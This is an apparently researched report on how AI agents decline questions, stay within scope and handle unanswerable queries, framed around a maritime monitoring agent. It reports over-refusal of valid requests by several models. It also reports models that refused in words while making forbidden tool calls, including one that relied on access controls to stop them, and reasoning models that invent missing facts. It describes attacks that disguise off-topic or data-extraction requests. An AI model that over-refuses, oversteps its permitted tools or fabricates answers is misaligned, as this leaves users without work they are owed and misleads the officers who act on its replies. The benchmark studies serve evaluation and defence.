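Suppose an agent is asked 100 questions about vessels, and c is 9. On 60 of them the vessels broadcast all night, and the agent has a 0.95 chance of being right. On the other 40 the tracks have gaps, and its chance is 0.60. If it answers everything, it gets 57 + 24 = 81 right and 19 wrong on average, for a score of 81 − 9 × 19 = −90. If it declines the 40 doubtful questions, it gets 57 right and 3 wrong on average, for a score of 57 − 9 × 3 = +30.

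| | Answers everything | Declines the 40 doubtful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 81 | 57 |
| Wrong | 19 | 3 |
| Answer rate | 100% | 60% |
| Selective risk | 19% | 5% |
| Accuracy over all 100 | 81% | 57% |
| Score with c = 9 | −90 | +30 |
| Score if each silence also costs 4 | −90 | −130 |

Accuracy, the share of all questions that the agent gets right, reverses the ranking of the two policies. A developer who chose between them by accuracy would release the version that makes more than six times as many mistakes.

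### When silence has a cost

The last row of the table drops the assumption that declining is free. If each declined question costs a points, declining scores −a, and the agent should answer if p − c(1 − p) > −a. Rearranging gives a lower threshold:

p > (c − a)/(1 + c)

When c is 9 and a is 4, the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The agent should then answer the 40 doubtful questions too, because answering one loses 3 points on average and declining loses 4. If a were greater than c, the threshold would be negative and the agent should answer everything, however poor its evidence.

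Declining to answer may well cause harm in an understaffed control room. When several analysts are on duty, one of them can take a question the agent has declined, look at the track and call the port. A lone officer on the night shift, who may also be answering the radio, might not get to it before the vessel leaves. An answer with a 60 per cent chance of giving the right position could then be much better than no answer.

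But a shortage of staff also raises c, because nobody is free to catch a wrong answer before the patrol boat sails. If c rose to 19 while a stayed at 4, the threshold would be 0.75, and the agent should decline the doubtful questions again. So an agency can't conclude from a staff shortage alone that its agent should answer more often.

When the agent declines to answer, it can still help the officer by giving the last recorded position, the time of the next satellite pass and its reason for declining. This helps only if the officer doesn't read the reply as an all-clear.

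### Why scoring by accuracy rewards guessing

Most of the tests that developers use to compare models score declining no better than a wrong answer. In the rule's terms, these tests set c to 0, so the threshold is also 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, that this helps explain why models still state falsehoods with confidence. They prove that declining is never the best response under right-or-wrong grading, because "I don't know" always scores 0 and a guess with any chance of being right scores more than 0 on average.

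Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, has a language model mark replies out of 10, but "I don't know" may score lower under its marking guide than a fair reply that contains factual errors. Developers use scores like these to choose training data, methods and models for release, so the incentive to guess affects the product. Kalai and colleagues doubt that extra tests for hallucination will help much while the main tests reward guessing. They propose adding a penalty for wrong answers to the existing tests and stating it in each question.

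The argument also covers agents that look things up. A monitoring agent doesn't have to remember where a vessel was, but when its query returns nothing useful, right-or-wrong grading still favours inventing an answer over admitting that it found none. Ai2's tests for Shippy may have a mild form of this problem. The LLM judge scores each criterion from 0 to 1, so a wrong list of vessels can score no lower than 0 for accurate data. The agent therefore loses no points by guessing, unless the experts write scenarios in which declining is the correct response or penalise errors under another criterion.

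A revised version appeared in *Nature* in 2026. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call a question "open rubric" if the model can read how the tester will score errors and abstentions. They tested models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but with a penalty of one point for each error, it scores about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

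These figures also show that a model can decline often and still be unreliable when it answers. GPT-5-mini declined 63 per cent of the questions, yet about 57 per cent of the answers it gave were wrong (its selective risk). With c at 9, both models would have done better by declining every question.

The team then tested a simple safeguard on four larger models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if its answers disagreed. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports that this lowered accuracy for all four, with GPT-5 falling from 49 to 42 per cent. With a penalty of 1 for errors, GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28 per question, and the other three models also improved. A developer who went by accuracy would therefore have rejected the safeguard, even though it improved scores once errors were penalised. When the team stated the penalty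 in the question, the safeguard improved every model's score at every penalty tested, including zero. This is good evidence about what the scoring rewards, but it does not show how much of the guessing in deployed models comes from past scoring.

### Replies to the argument

The 2025 paper attributes false answers both to the model lacking the fact and to training that rewarded it for answering anyway. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that the paper has no experiment that separates the two. The difference matters when fixing an agent. If Shippy gave a wrong position because its database lacked a satellite pass, better scoring could teach it to decline but could not supply the position.

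Ravikumar (2026) agrees in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that benchmarks should credit declining, which he calls necessary but not sufficient. He also wants testers to score abstention for lack of confidence separately from refusal on policy grounds. Shippy's testers should do the same. Otherwise, an agent that correctly refused a hundred military requests might appear good at recognising gaps in satellite coverage.

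Another objection, which Wei Xing raises in Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, is that users may leave a chatbot that answers "I don't know" to 30 per cent of their queries. The percentage is speculative, but the formula can account for the objection with a positive value of a. However, a company's a includes lost subscriptions, which do not matter to a fisheries officer. A general-purpose model tuned to keep customers may therefore have a threshold that is too low for patrol work.

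A single model may also be unable to follow whatever threshold a question states, though Kalai and colleagues suggested it might. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt that varied the target during training and failed. It also cites another group's argument that one model lacks the capacity to serve every penalty. In Moon's tests of small open models, offering the words "I abstain" greatly increased abstention, but raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 hardly changed it.

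Finally, users rarely state a threshold, as the *Nature* article acknowledges. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) therefore scores products that answer from a collection of documents without telling them the scoring rule. It deducts 4 points for an error, which puts the threshold at 0.8. Withholding the rule is closer to how officers use Shippy, since an officer who asks about a vessel does not say how serious a mistake would be.

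### Setting a threshold from past cases

Conformal abstention avoids putting a price on errors. The developer chooses a maximum error rate and uses past cases to find a threshold that keeps to it. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, describe a simple version for systems that turn questions into database queries. The developer collects n past questions with known correct answers and has the system attempt each one and give a confidence score. For any cut-off score, the developer can then count the questions that the system would have answered wrongly. The threshold is the lowest cut-off at which

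(wrong answers + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the chosen maximum. The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next question goes wrong.

With 99 past questions and α at 10 per cent, a threshold qualifies only if the system answered at most nine of them wrongly. With only eight past questions, even a perfect record gives 1/9, or 11 per cent, so no threshold qualifies and the system must decline every question. A 1 per cent limit requires at least 99 past questions, even if none was answered wrongly.

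This method does not need calibrated probabilities, which is a considerable advantage with language models because their stated confidence is often too high. The confidence score only has to rank questions. If it ranks them poorly, the limit still holds, but the system declines more often.

The guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including the declined ones. A system that answered 20 questions out of 100 and got 10 of them wrong would meet a 10 per cent limit, even though half its answers were wrong. An officer who reads "certified to 10 per cent" will probably take this as a limit on selective risk, which the certificate does not control.

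Keeping selective risk low can mean declining a lot. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives a minimum. If a system would be wrong on a share μ of questions when it answers them all, and the error rate among its answers must not exceed α, it has to decline at least

(μ − α)/(1 − α)

of them, when each answer is simply right or wrong. For one task with an error rate of 24 per cent and a limit of 10, this comes to 15.6 per cent. In the example of 100 vessel questions, μ is 0.19, and a limit of 5 per cent gives a minimum of about 15 questions. But the minimum assumes that the agent can pick out exactly the questions it would get wrong. The agent in the example knows only that 40 questions are doubtful, and has to decline all of them to reach 5 per cent.

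A single confidence score can also be high when the data can't answer the question. Suppose an officer asks how many small boats were in a reserve last night, and no sensor could have detected them. The agent could run the query fifty times, get zero each time and report high confidence. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) proposes two scores, one for whether the question is answerable and one for whether the answer is correct, and has the system answer only if both pass their thresholds. For a monitoring agent, the answerability score could come partly from records of sensor coverage, which don't depend on the model's estimate of its own reliability.

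### Changing data and disputed labels

The conformal guarantee depends on an assumption called exchangeability. Roughly, the new questions must be so similar to the past ones that shuffling them together would make no difference. Live vessel data fit this assumption poorly because fleets move with the seasons and satellites can fail, as one of the two radar satellites over coastal waters did in December 2021. Crews who learn where patrols go may also change their behaviour. A new model or a rewritten skill also changes the agent's answers and confidence scores.

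In an example from Moon, a threshold set on one collection of quiz questions and applied to another scored worse at the 0.75 level than a prompt that only offered the option to abstain. Recalibrating often on recent cases could remedy this for a monitoring agent, but only if someone finds out the right answers. A patrol might not confirm what a vessel was doing until weeks after the question, or no patrol might go. Patrols also tend to visit vessels already under suspicion, so the confirmed cases would be a poor sample of everything officers ask about.

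Even with plenty of past cases, the certificate depends on how the answers were marked. Liu and colleagues tested this on four specialist models, using 508 questions from a standard benchmark. Each model wrote 50 queries per question, and its confidence was the share of them that returned the most common result. The usual way to mark the chosen query is to run it and a reference query on one sample database and compare the results. This is lenient, because two different queries can return the same result by chance. On a quiet night, for instance, a query with the wrong boundary for a marine reserve and one with the right boundary could both return an empty list.

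The researchers had set the limit at 10 per cent, and under the lenient marking all four models appeared to keep roughly to it. They then marked the same answers with a stricter test, in which the two queries had to agree on many databases. This raised the measured rate by between 2.73 and 10.23 percentage points, in the worst case from 9.8 to 20.0 per cent.

Two database experts also marked the answers of two of the models without knowing how either test had marked them. They put the error rates at 20.0 and 17.2 per cent, about twice the limit. The stricter test was also unreliable. The experts judged only 36 or 37 per cent of the answers it rejected to be wrong, and they found errors in 15 to 18 per cent of the answers it accepted. The researchers specified the comparison of the two tests in advance, but they calculated the certificate's risk under the experts' marks afterwards, and only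 for two models. The exact figures are therefore less certain than the finding that the label matters.

In the same experiment, the researchers set the threshold on some databases and tested it on others, which breaks exchangeability. The error rate under the lenient marking never went above 11 per cent. By this rough comparison, the choice of label did far more damage than the change of data. The comparison may not hold for a live fishery, which may change more than benchmark databases do.

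Shippy's closest equivalent to the lenient test is Skylight's standard for accurate data, which treats Skylight's own map as correct. A certificate based on this standard would limit only how often Shippy disagrees with the map. If a classifier made a mistake and Shippy repeated it, the answer would count as right. An analyst's reading of the track would be a better label, and a report from an observer on board would be better still, but both cost more and cover fewer vessels.

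### Costs, probabilities and who sets them

No formula gives the value of c, which varies with the harm a wrong answer does. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* gives the example that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity limit of a lift. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last, but don't give numerical values.

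At sea, a wrong answer to a single question can do two kinds of harm. If the agent reports a vessel that isn't there, the agency wastes fuel and a day's patrol. If it reports an empty reserve while a trawler is fishing inside, the agency loses a case and the reserve's fish are taken. One value of c can't represent both, so a careful developer would set separate thresholds for reporting presence and absence. The right threshold also depends on how the answer will be used. An officer planning a route might accept a position that is 60 per cent likely to be right, but nobody should put that position in a court file.

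The formula can't supply accurate probabilities either, and calibration alone isn't enough. In the example of 100 questions, an agent that gave every answer an 81 per cent chance of being right would be perfectly calibrated, because 81 of its answers would be right. With a threshold of 0.9, it would decline every question and score 0, whereas an agent that could tell the clear tracks from the broken ones would score 30. An overconfident agent that put the doubtful answers at 0.92 would answer everything and score −90.

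Models also fail to act on the probabilities they report. According to *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), models kept answering hard questions as the stated penalty rose, although their reported confidence stayed the same. A developer can instead have ordinary software compare the confidence score with the threshold and block the answer if the score is too low. This would make abstention a hard limit, like the one Ai2 uses for other users' data, but its reliability would still depend on the accuracy of the score.

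Someone then has to choose the threshold. The developer has the test results, but the agency knows what it loses on a wasted patrol and answers for the consequences. If the developer sets a single threshold for everyone, it in effect decides how many false alarms a patrol service in another country should tolerate. It would be more sensible for the developer to publish the answer rate and selective risk at several thresholds, and for the agency to choose among them for each kind of question. Skylight's 15 standards do not provide for this choice. Letting the agency choose would still not protect the crew of a wrongly identified vessel, who bear much of the harm from a mistaken boarding and have no say in the threshold.

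## Benchmark tests of keeping an agent to its subject

A threshold for declining applies only to questions within an agent's scope. If the system prompt says "maritime questions only", the model first has to identify which questions are maritime, even when a user disguises another request as one. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this, using 20 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and six closed models, which companies offer only as a service.

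### Twenty-one agents and 3,351 exam questions

The team made 21 agents from each model by writing a separate system prompt for each agent. One agent answered routine questions for a bank's customers, and another helped people find hotels. Each prompt listed what the agent could and could not do, supplied a standard reply for requests outside its scope and gave examples of good answers.

The off-topic questions came from a standard collection of multiple-choice exams in subjects from astronomy to virology. A small language model removed questions relevant to an agent's work, but it checked each question against only one randomly chosen agent. All 21 agents later received the remaining questions, so a few may have been on-topic for some agents.

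Another model then rewrote every question to look like part of the agent's ordinary work. In an automated check, almost 99 per cent of the rewritten questions kept their original content. Lei and colleagues think a person could easily recognise the disguise. They tested each model on both versions in English, Chinese and Hindi, including 211,113 reworded questions per model.

To measure over-refusal, the team also needed questions that the agents should answer. ChatGPT-5 wrote 50 for each agent, and three annotators replaced any that they did not all consider on-topic.

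### Similar scores, opposite faults

The 12 models in the paper's main comparison wrongly answered an average of 30.3 per cent of the plain off-topic questions and 74.2 per cent of the reworded ones. The paper's introduction reports these averages as 12.24 and 70.72 per cent, but both figures come from the English results of just three large models, and the second is the increase in percentage points between plain and reworded questions. Those three models wrongly answered 82.96 per cent of the reworded questions.

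Lei and colleagues combine refusal and acceptance in one score. If A is the percentage of on-topic questions that the agent accepts, and R is the average of its refusal rates for plain and reworded off-topic questions, then

score = 2AR/(A + R)

The score is the harmonic mean of A and R, which stays close to the lower of the two. An agent that refused everything would have an A of 0 and so a score of 0.

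Qwen-3 235B, an open model from Alibaba with 235 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), accepted 99.05 per cent of on-topic questions. It refused 99.32 per cent of the plain off-topic questions but only 28.70 per cent of the reworded ones, so its R is 64.01 and its score is 77.77. Mistral 24B accepted only 73.14 per cent of on-topic questions, but it refused 99.91 per cent of the plain off-topic questions and 76.44 per cent of the reworded ones, so its R is 88.18 and its score is 79.96.

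The two agents' scores differ by about two points, but they would behave very differently in a fisheries office. Qwen let through seven in ten disguised questions and rejected almost no valid ones, while Mistral rejected more than a quarter of the valid ones.

The score also ignores how often each kind of question comes up. Suppose officers ask 950 valid questions and 50 off-topic ones, and half of the off-topic questions are disguised. At the measured rates, Qwen would wrongly refuse about 9 questions and wrongly answer 18. Mistral would wrongly refuse 255 and wrongly answer 6. Mistral has the higher score but would make almost ten times as many mistakes. A developer should therefore report over-refusal, the share of valid questions that the agent declined, as a separate figure.

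The benchmark probably understates over-refusal. The team kept only questions that all three annotators considered on-topic, which removed the borderline ones that an agent is most likely to reject by mistake. Fifty questions are also too few to estimate a single agent's refusal rate precisely. An agent that accepted all 50 could still be rejecting up to about 6 per cent of valid questions. The benchmark counts an accepted question as a success even if the answer is wrong.

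Mistral over-refused more in Hindi, where it rejected 51 per cent of valid questions. For two other model families, Gemma and Phi, several of the published Chinese and Hindi scores differ from those the formula gives for their average rates, so the separate rates are safer to compare than the scores.

### Closed models

The best closed models did much better than any open one. The table gives their English results next to those of Qwen and Mistral.

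| Model | On-topic accepted | Plain off-topic refused | Reworded off-topic refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% | 97.45 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.09 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% | 89.04 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.1% | 99.9% | 76.4% | 79.96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 96.7% | 98.9% | 37.3% | 79.90 |
| Qwen-3 235B | 99.1% | 99.3% | 28.7% | 77.77 |
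| GPT-4o mini | 64.8% | 97.6% | 92.7% | 77.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% | 60.05 |

The companies' smaller models were much less reliable. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered 92 per cent of the plain off-topic questions, and GPT-4o mini rejected 35 per cent of the valid ones. Both kinds of error matter for Ai2's plan to use smaller models for simple lookups.

Models with high scores can still answer off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues also got ChatGPT-5 and a Claude Opus model to answer an off-topic coding question by disguising it further. They withheld the method, and one success with each model is not enough to estimate a failure rate.

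The benchmark has no known replication on models released in 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6, which Shippy uses. The nearest recent evidence is *ScopeBench* (2026), a 30-task pilot that tested whether eight models stayed within stated limits while working towards a goal. They did so in 34.4 to 86.7 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6's, but the most capable models as a group varied widely. These results suggest that the problem persisted in 2026, but they do not show how often these models would answer an off-topic question, such as one about astronomy in a bank's chat window.

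It is also unclear how much such an answer matters. Lei and colleagues argue that an agent that answers a harmless but forbidden question has lost control, and that more serious limits may fail too. That may be true of a model that ignores its prompt altogether. But a model could follow a ban on astronomy less strictly than a ban on legal verdicts, and the benchmark doesn't compare the two.

### Longer prompts and reminders

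A developer whose agent strays will probably first try adding to the prompt. Lei and colleagues tested the effect of doing so by building up their prompts in eight steps. With only the opening paragraph, Llama-3.3 70B refused 18 per cent of plain off-topic questions. Its refusal rate peaked with six parts and fell to 71 per cent with all eight.

Over the eight steps, the additions raised Mistral's refusal of reworded questions from 7 to 77 per cent but lowered its acceptance of valid questions from 91 to 72 per cent. An agency that adds prohibitions after each incident could end up with an agent that rejects ordinary requests, and it would not notice unless it also tested such requests.

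The team then added a reminder after the user's question. One version was an instruction to set the preceding text aside, return to the system prompt and decide whether to answer. It raised Llama-3.3 70B's score by 41 points to 94.99, and Qwen-3 30B's by 27 points to 91.86. Another version was an instruction to reduce the question to its simplest form before deciding, and it raised the same scores by 23 and 18 points. Both also required the model to begin its reply with an explicit yes or no, which may account for part of the gain.

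The reminders did not help every model. The reminder about the system prompt cut Gemma-3 27B's acceptance of valid questions from 74 to 37 per cent, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 97 to 57 per cent. Simplifying the question worked better for Flash-Lite, whose score rose from 79.90 to 83.57. GPT-5 gained about three points from either reminder.

With the reminder about the system prompt, Mistral accepted 80 per cent of valid questions in English but only 19 per cent in Hindi. A change to Shippy tested only in English could therefore make it refuse valid questions from users who write in other languages.

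Earlier turns in a conversation can also weaken a prompt. In a test of one agent, researchers asked plain off-topic questions after a model had already answered a disguised one. Llama-3.3 70B's refusal rate for plain questions fell from 99.6 per cent to 53 per cent, while Gemma's did not fall. A developer could reduce this risk by starting a new session after an off-topic answer, if something other than the model detects that answer.

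### Classifiers and fine-tuning

A classifier, usually a small separate model, can do that detection by comparing the user's message with the system prompt, and it blocks the message if it looks off-topic. Chua, Chan and Khoo (2024), in *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology*, built two such classifiers for Singapore's Government Technology Agency. They had GPT-4o write the training examples because a new service has no real user questions to train on.

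On about 17,000 held-out examples, 99 per cent of the messages that the better classifier flagged were off-topic, and it caught 99 per cent of all off-topic messages. GPT-4o with only an instruction to refuse scored 94 and 97 per cent. These scores understate the difference most services would see, because half the test examples were off-topic, a far larger share than usual. At these rates, the classifier would wrongly block about 10 of the 950 valid questions in the earlier example, and GPT-4o would block about 59.

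Both classifiers did worse on data from elsewhere. Their F1 scores, the harmonic mean of the two percentages on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.99 to 0.72 and from 0.97 to 0.83. The outside data is a rough test because it labels messages as benign or malicious, not as on-topic or off-topic. Still, the near-perfect results apply only to messages written by language models, and a tired officer on a night shift may write quite differently.

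A classifier can read the main model's internal activity as the model processes a message, instead of reading the message itself. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, trained such a classifier using only on-topic examples, so the developer does not have to anticipate off-topic requests. Off-topic requests close to the permitted subject were much harder to catch than distant ones. With the smaller of the two models they tested, performance fell sharply on a collection with 150 narrowly defined types of request. Ai2 could not use this method with Shippy's current model, because Anthropic does not give customers access to Claude's internal activity.

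Narrow fine-tuning trains the restriction into the model itself. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (Yunis, Huo and colleagues, 2024) compared it with other methods on a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters. One experiment permitted language tasks such as summarising text, and another permitted mathematics and programming. The ranges in the table cover both experiments.

| Method | Refused off-topic tasks of a type seen in training | Refused other off-topic tasks | Wrongly refused valid tasks |
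|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt only | 33–70% | 28–42% | 10–16% |
| Fine-tuning | 95–99% | 28–52% | 0–1% |
| Circuit breakers | 100% | 79–96% | 10–16% |
| Probe | 100% | 91–93% | 4–19% |

Circuit breakers are a form of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of unwanted requests. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity.

Fine-tuning almost eliminated over-refusal and worked well on the kinds of off-topic task included in its training data. On other kinds it did little better than a prompt, and no developer can list everything a user might ask. The probe generalised best but wrongly refused up to 19 per cent of valid tasks. Results varied considerably between tasks and the model is now old, so the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar requests is more useful than the exact percentages.

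Fine-tuning can also make a model less likely to refuse off-topic questions. Lei and colleagues trained two models on 2,000 examples from ten practice agents and reran their benchmark. Qwen-3 4B refused 3 per cent of plain off-topic questions, down from 60 per cent before training. The model had written the training answers to on-topic questions without a system prompt, which may have taught it to answer whatever it was asked.

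### Blocking tools

A developer can also restrict the agent's actions. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, measured how this affected six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models worked with simulated tools in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, while users tried to obtain protected data. In some runs, software checked every tool call, blocked the forbidden ones and removed personal details from the results.

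These controls reduced the share of runs that leaked personal data by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. They did not noticeably reduce the models' attempts to make forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. These results support Ai2's use of access tokens to protect other users' data.

Blocking tools does little to keep an agent on its subject, because an agent with no tools can still write a poem or explain a tax rule.

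### Refusing in words and acting anyway

All the refusal rates so far describe what models write, but an agent also sends commands to tools. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) tested whether a refusal in conversation carries over to those commands. They wrote 2,304 prompts in matched groups of three, covering finance, healthcare, education and law. The prompts in each group made the same request in ordinary chat, with tools available, and with both tools and pressure to comply. The researchers then used fixed rules to mark each tool call as safe or unsafe.

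The five open models refused between 44 and 76 per cent of harmful requests in chat. When the researchers repeated the refused requests with tools available, between 10 and 52 per cent led to an unsafe call. Under pressure, the highest figure rose to 66 per cent. Adding safety instructions to the system prompt lowered the rate of unsafe calls for every model, but unevenly. Gemma-3 27B's rate was 25 per cent with a neutral prompt and 3 per cent with the safety instructions, while Qwen3-14B's was 63 per cent with a neutral prompt and 39 per cent with the instructions.

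Part of the difference may come from the wording, because the versions with tools also named the tools and asked the model to use them. The requests were harmful, not just off-topic, and all five models date from 2025 or earlier. Small open models can also be a poor guide to the best current ones. *Empty Commitments* (2026) measured how often models promised to do something later that they could not do. Open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters did so in 45.9 per cent of replies and GPT-6.1 Sol in 4.4 per cent, although GPT-6.1 Sol graded its own replies. Some of the test requests asked the model to keep watch on something, as an officer might ask an agent to report if a vessel moves overnight.

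Larger commercial models have also refused in writing while making a forbidden call in the same exchange. Cartagena and Teixeira found 219 such cases across all six models they tested, even with safety instructions in the prompt. When the prompt encouraged tool use, 79 per cent of GPT-5.2's written refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Claude's result may not carry over to a monitoring agent like Shippy, which has to use its tools for nearly every answer. With a neutral prompt, Claude made no tool calls in 74 per cent of exchanges, and an exchange without a call counts as safe. Among exchanges in which a model did use a tool, only 11 to 24 per cent were free of forbidden calls, depending on the model.

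In one example, Claude recognised an attempt to manipulate it and decided not to cooperate, but then made the forbidden calls, reasoning that access controls would stop anything improper. The controls did stop the calls in that run. But a developer who relies on the model and the access controls to back each other up should test each without the other.

For Shippy, the most likely harm is modest, because the operations Ai2 describes only read Skylight's data. The agent might run a search for naval vessels, save the results to a file, and then decline to help locate the vessels. An LLM judge that read only the final reply would mark this as a correct refusal, so testers also have to examine the log of commands.

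A prompt can also tell an agent to stop partway through a task. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) added an instruction to quit when a task became too risky and tested it on 12 models in 144 high-stakes scenarios. Safety improved substantially, and the models completed only slightly fewer tasks. A maritime version of the instruction might tell the agent to stop before running a search if it would not be allowed to report the results.

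### On the subject but not the agent's to decide

None of these benchmarks tests a monitoring agent's hardest requests, which are on its subject but ask for a decision reserved for humans. OffTopicEval comes close because its bank agent's prompt forbids financial advice, but its off-topic questions come from unrelated exams, so none of them asks the agent which loan to take. That question is as much about banking as one about activating a card, and it is the nearest equivalent to asking Shippy whether a vessel broke the law.

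A topic classifier would allow the question "Is this vessel fishing illegally?", and it should, because the officer needs part of the answer. Ai2 could instead train a classifier to recognise requests for verdicts. That classifier would still miss replies that overstep after a proper request, such as the tactical advice Shippy gave during ordinary patrol planning. Blocking tools wouldn't help either, because facts and verdicts come from the same records.

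Marking replies only as accepted or refused is also too crude. The right response to the officer's question about the patrol gives the positions and leaves a person to judge the captain and decide whether to send the patrol. Both this reply and one that called the captain a poacher would count as acceptances under OffTopicEval's marking.

A better test could use matched groups, as Gupta and colleagues did. For each vessel record, testers would write one request for the facts, another for a verdict and a third that mixed the two. They would mark separately whether each reply gave the facts and whether it gave a verdict, then count withheld facts as over-refusals and verdicts as failures of the limit.

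The main difficulty would be agreeing on how to mark the replies. One expert might read "the vessel fished in a closed area and has no permit on file" as a statement of fact, and another as an accusation. Lei and colleagues replaced any on-topic question on which their annotators disagreed, but a maritime test should keep sentences like this one and record the disagreement, because officers will read them in real replies.

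## Benchmark tests of questions the data cannot answer

If an officer asks Shippy which boats in a reserve lack a licence, the question is on topic, but Shippy can answer it only if it has licence records. Researchers study this problem by giving models questions known to be unanswerable and counting how often the models decline.

### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of this kind, with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. It sorts the unanswerable questions into six groups. The maritime examples in the table are invented.

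| Kind of question | Why a model should abstain | Maritime example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | How many boats will enter the reserve next year? |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did the patrol release this vessel? (No patrol stopped it.) |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Is the reserve closed to trawlers at the moment? |
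| Subjective | The answer depends on a point of view | Which fleet behaves worst? |
| Underspecified context | The material supplied lacks a necessary fact | When will the patrol boat arrive? (Nobody gave its speed.) |
| Underspecified intent | The user's meaning is unclear | What's going on near the island? |

Their main measure is abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstained. An agent that abstained on everything would score 100 per cent, so they also measured precision, the share of abstentions that were appropriate. Precision was generally high, so the models rarely abstained without good reason. Replies that expressed doubt or answered only part of the question also counted as abstentions, so a carefully qualified answer about a vessel would count.

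The models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several versions of Llama. Recall ranged from almost perfect on one set of unknowable questions to almost zero on a set of medical questions with missing details. Average recall hardly changed with size across Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. A small Llama model marked the answers and agreed with human markers on 88 per cent of a sample, so small differences between models mean little.

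Kirichenko and colleagues also found that reasoning training, which teaches a model to write out long working before it answers, made models worse at abstaining. On average, the two reasoning models they tested had 24 per cent lower recall than similar models without this training. The reasoning models often invented the missing fact and gave a definite answer, even when they had expressed uncertainty in their working.

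This finding may not hold for all reasoning models. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University tested an ordinary and a reasoning version of Qwen3-235B on a different set of unanswerable questions in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026). Without search tools, the ordinary version abstained on 52.8 per cent of the questions and the reasoning version on 53.3 per cent. Raising the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o4-mini from low to high lowered its abstention rate only from 46.6 to 45.4 per cent. The loss of abstention may therefore depend on how a developer trains the model.

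AbstentionBench's published scores are for models that companies have since replaced. Tests that use database questions provide better evidence on current models and are closer to what a monitoring agent does.

### A licence question without a licence field

A text-to-SQL system uses a model to translate ordinary questions into SQL, the language most databases use for requests. Ai2 stopped letting Shippy's model write its own database requests, but the model still has to match the officer's words to the command-line tool's filters, so it can make the same kind of mistake as a text-to-SQL system.

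Suppose a tracking system holds this invented table of last night's records:

| vessel | length_m | registry_no | area | activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 31 | 4471 | Reserve | fishing |
| Brisa | 14 | (blank) | Reserve | fishing |
| Coral | 27 | 8820 | Reserve | transit |
| Delfín | 22 | 5106 | Reserve | fishing |

An officer asks, "Which vessels were fishing in the reserve without a licence?" The table has no licence field. A model that is determined to answer may use the nearest thing:

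```
SELECT vessel FROM sightings
WHERE area = 'Reserve' AND activity = 'fishing'
AND registry_no IS NULL
```

The database runs this query without an error and returns Brisa. But the registry number may be blank only because nobody entered it for such a small boat, and Aurora's licence may have expired. If Brisa's number had been on file, the query would have returned an empty list, and the officer might have concluded that every boat was licensed. A good reply would list the three boats that were fishing and explain that the system holds no licence records.

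*EARS* (Xie, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports this mistake in a deployed assistant for merchants on the shopping platform Shopify. A merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50 years old, but the assistant had no access to customers' gender or age. It searched for customers with the tags "male" and "30-50 years old", found none, and told the merchant that there were no such customers.

Unanswerable questions are common enough to matter. *Query Carefully* (Saxer, Aigner and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of a commercial text-to-SQL product in which 20 per cent of users' questions were problematic, for instance because they were ambiguous or not covered by the database.

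Saxer and colleagues had GPT-4o generate unanswerable questions for a cancer database, selected 80 by hand and tested Llama 3.3 70B on them. When the prompt included rules about declining and worked examples, the model detected nearly every question about a missing column. One such question was about the three-dimensional structure of a protein, for which the database has no plausible substitute. The licence question is harder because the registry number looks close enough to use. The worked examples also came from the same 80 questions, which probably made the test easier.

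### Stopping before the query

A text-to-SQL system can stop before it writes a bad query. The earliest it can do so is during schema linking, when the model chooses which tables and columns to use. *Reliable Text-to-SQL with Adaptive Abstention* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can abstain at this step.

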